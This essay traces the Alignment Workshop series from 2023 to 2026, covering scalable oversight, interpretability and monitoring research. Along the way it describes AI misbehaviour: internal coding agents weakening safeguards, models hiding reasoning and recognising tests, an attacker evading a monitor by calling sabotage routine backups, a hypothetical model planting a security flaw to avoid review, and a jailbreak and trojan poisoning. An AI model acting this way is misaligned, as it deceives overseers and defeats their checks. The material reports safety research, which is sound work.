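Leike wanted to use scalable oversight to train AI to do alignment research. He thought some alignment problems may have no solution simple enough for people to find in the time available. With a level 2 assistant, researchers could accept a proposal if the assistant found no flaw that they could confirm. When someone asked about tasks outside all the levels, Leike said that alignment research itself could still fall within them. Computer scientists prove theorems about problems that no computer can solve, and people might similarly be able to judge an alignment technique that works on tasks they cannot judge.

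Leike himself raised the main objection, that training would reward proposals that look good to people, including ones with a hidden flaw. He replied that if alignment research is no easier to judge than to produce, people have a serious problem anyway, because nobody could convince a colleague of a good idea and everyone would have to think of it separately. This is a reasonable argument that researchers can recognise good ideas from other people. But the plan also requires them to reject bad ideas from a system whose training has made it good at persuading them, which the argument does not cover.

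AI has since taken over a good deal of ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from more capable agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported estimated success rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

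AI agents seem to be worse at research judgement than at carrying out tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises interviews in which OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key pre-training insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

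None of these figures measures how often a reviewer would catch a subtle flaw in an AI's alignment proposal, which was Leike's question. Even in mathematics, where errors are unusually definite, results have needed careful checking. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Alignment proposals can rarely be judged so clearly. OpenAI also has direct evidence that trust is a problem. According to EconoTimes, the company reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

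### Olah: reverse-engineering neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, knew that some of the audience doubted the whole field. A longtime colleague had once called all interpretability research "bullshit", and Olah invited anyone who agreed to argue about it afterwards. Olah had led the interpretability team at OpenAI and described having worked "here with our hosts", further evidence that OpenAI was the venue.

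Olah compared a trained network to a program that exists only in compiled form. Programmers write readable source code and then convert it into machine instructions, but training produces the network's numbers directly. The aim is to recover something like the missing source code. Olah expected this to be harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, a very complicated program, but still possible.

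The clearest examples came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some of its neurons respond to features of the image, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The weights, the numbers that connect neurons, combine features into circuits. One neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Another detects a dog's head and neck, and a neuron for right-facing dog heads excites that neuron only when the head is on the correct side. Olah's team studied the curve detectors closely enough to write a replacement circuit by hand.

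An audience member questioned the pictures that Olah used as labels for neurons. Researchers make these pictures by starting with random noise and changing it until a neuron responds strongly. Olah said the pictures were mostly like variable names in a program, and that the real explanation was in the weights, which researchers can trace back to the input.

Language models contain circuits too. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared, the circuit helps the model continue a second "Ada" with "Lovelace". Many induction heads form at nearly the same time in training, and the model's error drops visibly when they do. Olah thought a generalised version was probably the main reason models can learn from examples in a prompt.

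The main obstacle was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Olah's group had shown this in very small networks, where five features could share two dimensions. If the features' directions are evenly spaced, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and activating one feature causes a false reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31, on each neighbour. The network can filter out a reading that weak. Errors become likely when several features are active together, so superposition works best for features that rarely occur.

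Olah expected superposition to be worse in language models than in image models, because text contains so many rare concepts. When asked what a feature is, he admitted he had no good definition. He wanted one that did not depend on human concepts, since a network may use concepts that people lack.

Olah hoped eventually to show that a model would not deliberately do a particular harmful thing in any situation. Researchers would have to establish that no feature in the model takes part in doing it deliberately. Olah called this aim ambitious and "kind of crazy". Superposition worried him more than the size of modern models. AI might automate much of the work, but a rare feature hidden in superposition could change a model's behaviour without warning.

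Roger Grosse's lightning talk was about another way to explain a model's output. Influence functions estimate which training examples contributed most to it. He presented the method again at the New Orleans workshop, in *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* (Grosse, 2023).

### Interpretability by the end of 2026

Two leading teams have since moved away from complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was shifting to problems whose solution would directly help to make AGI safe. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) said that Anthropic's team now prefers work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

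This is partly because models have begun to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes reading a model's written reasoning a weaker safeguard. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems, and these investigations often depend on knowing what the model was computing when it acted.

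A newer method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a model together. One is trained to turn a list of internal numbers into a description, and the other to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. A description that omits important information makes the reconstruction worse. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its written output did not mention this. Hobbhahn's counts of written remarks would have missed these cases. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but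 Lindsey did not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on InceptionV1 and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes Olah's diagnosis and thinks the two of them misread the evidence. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes the confusing neurons to weak tools and ordinary faults in the network's design. In a network with a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, whereas the two had originally found almost none. Many neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs started with one job and added related ones. For example, a neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

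In early checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the units examined had one main job and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. The exact shares depend on what counts as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) admired Goodfire's work but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' private models.

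Such results also need good controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. It warns that several popular interpretability methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If Cammarata is right, researchers can study neurons directly, which makes the work much easier. Olah's safety goal would still be some way off, because a guarantee about everything a model might do has to cover the last few per cent.

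### Hendrycks: many partial measures

Hendrycks did not think anyone would "solve" alignment the way a mathematician solves a problem. He divided the technical work by how it lowers risk. Robustness makes a system less vulnerable, monitoring helps people find hazards early, and alignment makes the model itself less hazardous in case the other protections fail. Better institutions would have to support this work.

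His main example of robustness was an experiment for studying reward hacking without collecting new human ratings at each step. Researchers use real human comparisons to train a "gold" reward model, which stands in for what people want. The gold model labels artificial comparisons, which the researchers use to train a second, less accurate "proxy" model. They then train a system to score well with the proxy and grade it with both models. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the system is exploiting the proxy's mistakes. But the gold model is also imperfect, so a system could score well with both and still disappoint people.

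Monitoring might catch unusual behaviour that a better proxy does not prevent, such as the car blocking the on-ramp in Steinhardt's example. A detector could flag the behaviour and switch the system to a more cautious policy. Hendrycks expected Christiano's lightning talk to apply the idea inside the network, where a detector would check for unusual processing even if the output seemed normal.

Researchers could practise detecting deception by looking for trojans, or hidden triggers. A self-driving car might pass every test and then misbehave when it sees a sticky note at a certain place on a stop sign. An attacker could cause this by adding a few dozen altered images to training data from the internet. Hendrycks compared such a model to one that hides its intentions until nobody can stop it. One group of researchers could plant trojans and another could try to find them, so that both would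 improve. He argued that people who cannot find trojans planted by others have little chance of finding those of a very clever AI. Finding planted trojans would be less conclusive than failing to find them because, as in Leike's trial, a planted flaw may be easier to recognise than one that arose by itself.

Hendrycks also wanted safety research to improve safety by more than general progress would. Training a model on ten times as much data may raise its safety scores, but only because the model is more capable overall. He therefore preferred honesty to truthfulness as a research goal. An honest model asserts what it believes, but a truthful one must also be right, and most machine learning already aims to make models right more often. When an audience member raised the connection between safety and capability, he agreed that capability can help safety. For example, language models' grasp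 of common-sense morality had made wildly wrong readings of instructions less of a worry.

This approach depends on measuring behaviour that people usually describe only in words. The Machiavelli benchmark, which Hendrycks previewed, does so in text-based adventure games. His team labelled the games for harm to other characters, lies, and the resources and influence that a player gains. One of his definitions of deception uses the probability *P* that another character gives to each action the player might take. A player who is about to take action *a* has left a false impression if *P*(*a*′) − *P*(*a*) exceeds a chosen threshold for a different action *a*′. This definition identifies when a player misleads someone but does not establish intent.

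Agents that pursue reward in such games often learn to behave badly, because betrayal is rewarded. Hendrycks expected that ethical agents would generally earn somewhat less reward, but in an early result a penalty for gaining power reduced an agent's influence without lowering its score. It may therefore be possible to remove some bad behaviour with little loss of reward, at least in a game.

Hand-labelling on this scale takes a lot of work, and Ethan Perez's lightning talk offered a faster way to produce tests. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) had language models write the test questions, with varying amounts of human help. Crowdworkers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels. These results support the quality of the questions, but Cotra's doubts about what a good score means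 apply to these tests too.

Hendrycks ended by telling academics in the audience about new funding. The US National Science Foundation had opened a $20 million call for AI safety research the day before, after a year of negotiation and with Cotra's help. In the questions that followed, though, he said that competitive pressure between developers would probably affect the outcome more than the hazards of the AI systems themselves, and that making AI go well would take cooperation among many parties.

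## How the series developed after San Francisco

When a second workshop met ten months after the first, governance was one of its four themes, alongside oversight, robustness and interpretability.

### New Orleans, December 2023

The New Orleans workshop took place on 10 and 11 December 2023, just before NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. FAR.AI hosted it, and Tan counts 149 participants, nearly twice as many as in San Francisco. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave a keynote, and there were 12 other long talks and 25 lightning talks.

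Open Philanthropy's grant of $166,500 followed other support for FAR.AI that August. The grant comes to about $1,100 per participant. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures, a foundation that also lists the grant, says whether it covered the whole cost.

FAR.AI's event page, *New Orleans Alignment Workshop*, lists 35 recorded talks, none by the seven main speakers from San Francisco. At least seven of the lightning speakers returned: Barak, Bowman, Grosse, Kolter, Sohl-Dickstein, Aleksander Madry and Vincent Conitzer. Kolter, who had argued in San Francisco for checking language models' output by hand, gave a live demonstration in which he got GPT-3.5 to explain how to hotwire a car. Bowman presented tests of debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge. Debate made the judges' conclusions more accurate, but keeping the arguments short and simple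 was still difficult.

Owain Evans, one of the new speakers, discussed a problem similar to Cotra's. A model that can reason from facts it learned in training, without seeing them in the prompt, might use those facts to cheat on safety tests. GPT-4 still struggled with complex reasoning of this kind.

Gleave recalled Sutskever's "excellent talk" in February on taking AGI seriously, and added that "even then, I sensed a bit of hesitation". He could have meant the audience's hesitation, but he went on to say that Sutskever had done more than almost anyone to build such systems, so he may have meant that even Sutskever spoke cautiously. Gleave credited two later events, rather than the workshop, with changing people's minds. GPT-4 came out two weeks after the workshop and surprised him. A few months after that, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety released a public statement, signed by the heads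 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that compared the risk from advanced AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

Gleave argued that the harm an AI can do depends on both its abilities and its affordances, the actions its surroundings allow, such as browsing the web, running code or moving a robot. He also thought that speed alone could change the world radically. If an AI ran 50 times faster than people but was otherwise no better, waiting an hour for a person's reply would be like waiting two days. Even if it did exactly what well-meaning designers wanted, people would have to hold it back or lose track of most of what it did, a problem Gleave had no complete answer to.

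Gleave argued for robustness research by citing FAR.AI's attack on KataGo, a Go program far stronger than the original AlphaGo. KataGo fails to detect when an opponent is about to capture a ring-shaped group of its stones. An automated opponent that exploited this won 72% of its games even when KataGo used 10 million search steps per move, about a thousand times more than anyone would use against a human. Gleave added that robustness is desirable only together with oversight, because otherwise it produces a system that reliably does the wrong thing.

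### Later editions

FAR.AI held six more workshops by the end of 2026. The dates in the table are from its *Past Events* list. Attendance figures and themes are from its write-ups: *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024), *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024), *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). ICML and ICLR are large machine learning conferences like NeurIPS.

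| Place and date | Attendance | Conference nearby | Main themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 21 July 2024 | 129 | ICML | AI with formal safety guarantees, robustness, interpretability, governance, tests for dangerous abilities |
| Santa Cruz, California, 24–25 October 2024 | 160 | None | Threat models, monitoring, governance and security, interpretability, robustness, oversight |
| Singapore, 23 April 2025 | Over 150 | ICLR | Robustness, control of AI systems that resist oversight, security, governance |
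| San Diego, 1–2 December 2025 | Over 300 | NeurIPS | Safety cases, control, cybersecurity, models' awareness of tests, interpretability |
| London, 2–3 March 2026 | Over 200 | None | Interpretability, scalable oversight, evaluation, safety standards and regulation |
| Seoul, 6 July 2026 | Nearly 200 | ICML | Reliable measurement, automated AI research, open-weight models, regulation |

FAR.AI's *2024 Year in Review* (2024) calls the Vienna and Santa Cruz meetings its largest yet. By FAR.AI's own figures, this is true only of Santa Cruz, unless it was counting side events. In Vienna, about 250 people attended a social event and nearly 100 attended an informal "unconference" the next day.

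No edition followed Seoul in 2026. FAR.AI's newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment*, from around the start of that year, announced a Bay Area workshop for winter 2026. The *Events* page now lists one in San Francisco for 24 and 25 April 2027, presumably the same meeting postponed.

### How the meetings changed

After FAR.AI took over, researchers from AI labs and universities kept a role by serving on programme committees. *Vienna Alignment Workshop* lists members from Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Safety Institute, Oxford and the University of Texas at Austin, and *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lists researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* lists a committee of two academics, one from KAIST in South Korea and one from Fudan University in China.

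The San Francisco guests were mainly machine learning researchers. From New Orleans onwards, people from nonprofits and governments came too. Admission is still selective, with applicants filling in an expression of interest and FAR.AI choosing whom to invite. Five of the seven later workshops took place alongside a large machine learning conference, when many of the researchers the first organisers wanted to reach would have been in town anyway.

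San Francisco had nearly three lightning talks for each main talk. The balance later became more even. Vienna had 11 invited speakers and 12 lightning talks, and London had three opening or keynote talks, 12 main talks and 19 lightning talks.

FAR.AI publishes recordings much sooner than Ngo, who announced the San Francisco ones seven months after the event. Its write-up of the London workshop linked to recordings after two weeks. But the published transcripts of Gleave's talk in New Orleans and Leike's in Vienna stop when the questions start, whereas the San Francisco transcripts include many of the audience's objections. According to the event page *London Alignment Workshop*, everything there was off the record except talks whose speakers chose otherwise, and the Seoul workshop had the same rule. Journalists could attend both, but could report private conversations only with the participants'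 explicit agreement.

Governance and security have grown more than any other topics in the programme. Speakers in San Francisco's main talks mentioned governance only briefly. In New Orleans, Gillian Hadfield proposed a national registry for AI, and in Santa Cruz a whole session covered AI security and policy in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China. The San Diego workshop gave more time to security. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported there that testers could still bypass the safeguards of every leading model, although for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Four of London's 12 main talks were about regulation or international governance, two of them by officials from the EU AI Office.

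The Seoul panel on governance discussed how to design rules. Stephen Casper contrasted the EU AI Office, which can fine companies, with the UK institute, which tests models by invitation. Myuhng-Joo Kim of South Korea's AI safety institute objected to making safety tests compulsory only above a certain amount of computing power, because a small specialised model can do serious harm and giving an ordinary model tools changes its risk whatever its size. Kim wanted the requirement to depend also on a model's demonstrated abilities, autonomy and breadth of use.

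### Scalable oversight from Leike to Schwettmann

In San Francisco, Leike mostly described experiments he wanted to see. By July 2024, when he gave the keynote in Vienna, he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and had experimental results. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) reports three experiments from his time at OpenAI.

The first experiment tested weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a small model supervises a larger one. Researchers trained the small model on correct answers to half of the data, had it label the other half, and trained the large model on those imperfect labels. The large model clearly outperformed its supervisor on ordinary language tasks but improved very little on reward modelling, the task that matters for RLHF. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will stop working well once models are more capable than the people who rate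 them. He acknowledged that the evidence is indirect, because people differ from small models.

The second experiment used planted flaws for training, where Leike had recommended them as a test. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, and the researchers trained a critic model to point them out. After training, the critic missed far fewer bugs. Leike estimated that getting the same improvement from a larger model would have taken about 30 times as much computing power in pre-training. But the test bugs were of the same kind as the training bugs. In a harder test, people tried to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. Those who had the critic's help did better on average, but the difference could have been chance, and Leike called the result a "resounding maybe". This was the most direct test of his 2023 proposal, which depended on critics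 helping people in this way.

The third experiment trained a model to write solutions that are easy to check. One "prover" solved school maths problems correctly, a second wrote wrong solutions designed to look convincing, and a small "verifier" learned to tell them apart. As training continued, people with 45 seconds per problem judged the solutions more accurately and more quickly. Training only for correct answers made their judgements worse. However, the model trained to write clearer solutions solved fewer problems than it could have. Leike suggested letting it work privately before writing a readable solution, but his team had not tried this.

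Leike also made what he called a bold claim, that getting a model to use its full ability on a task would do much to solve deception. If a monitor uses its full ability, and bad behaviour is easier to detect than to produce, the monitor should catch most bad behaviour by another model of similar size. He conceded that a model could behave well on most tasks and wait for a rare opportunity to misbehave, but said it would still have to spend some effort on each task deciding whether to act.

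In a test presented in San Diego, Asa Cooper Stickland's team at the UK AI Security Institute used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to monitor the stronger Claude 4.1 Opus for sabotage. With the monitor set to raise false alarms 1% of the time, 6% of attacks succeeded, partly because the attacker described them as routine work such as making backups. Leike's argument assumes a monitor about as capable as the model it watches, so this result does not refute it, but developers may not always have such a monitor.

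At the same workshop, Maja Trębacz of OpenAI described a successor to the critic that now reviews every code change inside the company. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. These reactions measure helpfulness, which was easier to improve than people's accuracy in Leike's experiment.

In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2025), Sarah Schwettmann of the AI research organisation Transluce looked beyond single answers and asked how close a whole system comes to failing once people are using it, even if its training matched their preferences perfectly. Transluce's tool Docent turns a loose description, such as "sycophancy", into detailed criteria for deciding whether a conversation contains it. Human experts could review these criteria in sensitive areas. Transluce then uses reinforcement learning to train an "investigator" model to find situations that produce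 the behaviour. In one case, the investigator played an anxious, depressed user, and the model Qwen encouraged that user to self-harm.

Such behaviour is rare, so an investigator would seldom receive a reward and would learn slowly. Transluce therefore rewards progress towards the behaviour, using a lower bound on how likely the behaviour is. Finding a failure does not show how often it happens in practice. Schwettmann wanted data from real users, or realistic simulations of them, to measure that.

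Bowman had presented debate in New Orleans, and two talks in London returned to it. Rory Greig of Google DeepMind showed that debate can reduce reward hacking when a language model acts as the judge, but Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute found that it can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's biases.

### What the organisers carried over

The organisers present the series as continuous, but they say little about what they took from San Francisco. *San Diego Alignment Workshop* and *London Alignment Workshop* both describe their events as successors to the San Francisco workshop. Tan wrote that the New Orleans workshop would build on the progress of earlier ones, but did not say what that progress was. FAR.AI's newsletter omits San Francisco from its list of the workshops that San Diego built on, perhaps because FAR.AI did not run it. The workshops have combined main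 and lightning talks since 2023, but no organiser attributes this format to the first meeting. The programme committees, the conference timing and the governance sessions all came later.

The people involved link the later workshops to San Francisco more clearly. Ngo spoke again in Santa Cruz, Gleave named Hendrycks as a co-organiser of the New Orleans workshop, and Conitzer spoke again in Vienna and London. Rohin Shah, whose talk is missing from the San Francisco recordings, gave a keynote in London on making theoretical alignment work more useful to experimental researchers.

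Shah's ideas also reached Santa Cruz through a colleague, Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) credits Shah with an example in which a model learns to value getting its code deployed. When developers later let it run its own experiments, it plants a security flaw so that it can deploy more code without review. Dragan once worried that a robot told to tidy a room would not know to spare a house of cards. Language models now contain that knowledge, but developers still have no reliable way to make it the goal a model pursues. Dragan's argument continues the San Francisco one about misaligned goals, but she worked with Shah and may not have got it from the workshop.

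### What participants say

There appears to be no public survey of attendees or published criticism of the series, so the record comes mostly from the organisers. FAR.AI's website quotes warm praise, some of it from people who served on the workshops' programme committees. Dragan, who calls the workshop her "go-to event in alignment", served on the Santa Cruz committee, and Brad Knox, who calls it his most productive academic event for the time spent, served on Vienna's.

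The most detailed independent account is *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), by a newcomer who attended the London workshop while on a Cambridge AI safety fellowship. About 15% of the fellows who applied were invited. The writer found the talks a quick way to survey the field but valued the conversations more, and had three or four arranged meetings a day. Two people independently recommended the same researcher, who then criticised the writer's project as if reviewing a paper. A chance meeting over coffee led to a possible collaboration. The writer stressed that these were a beginner's impressions of a single workshop.
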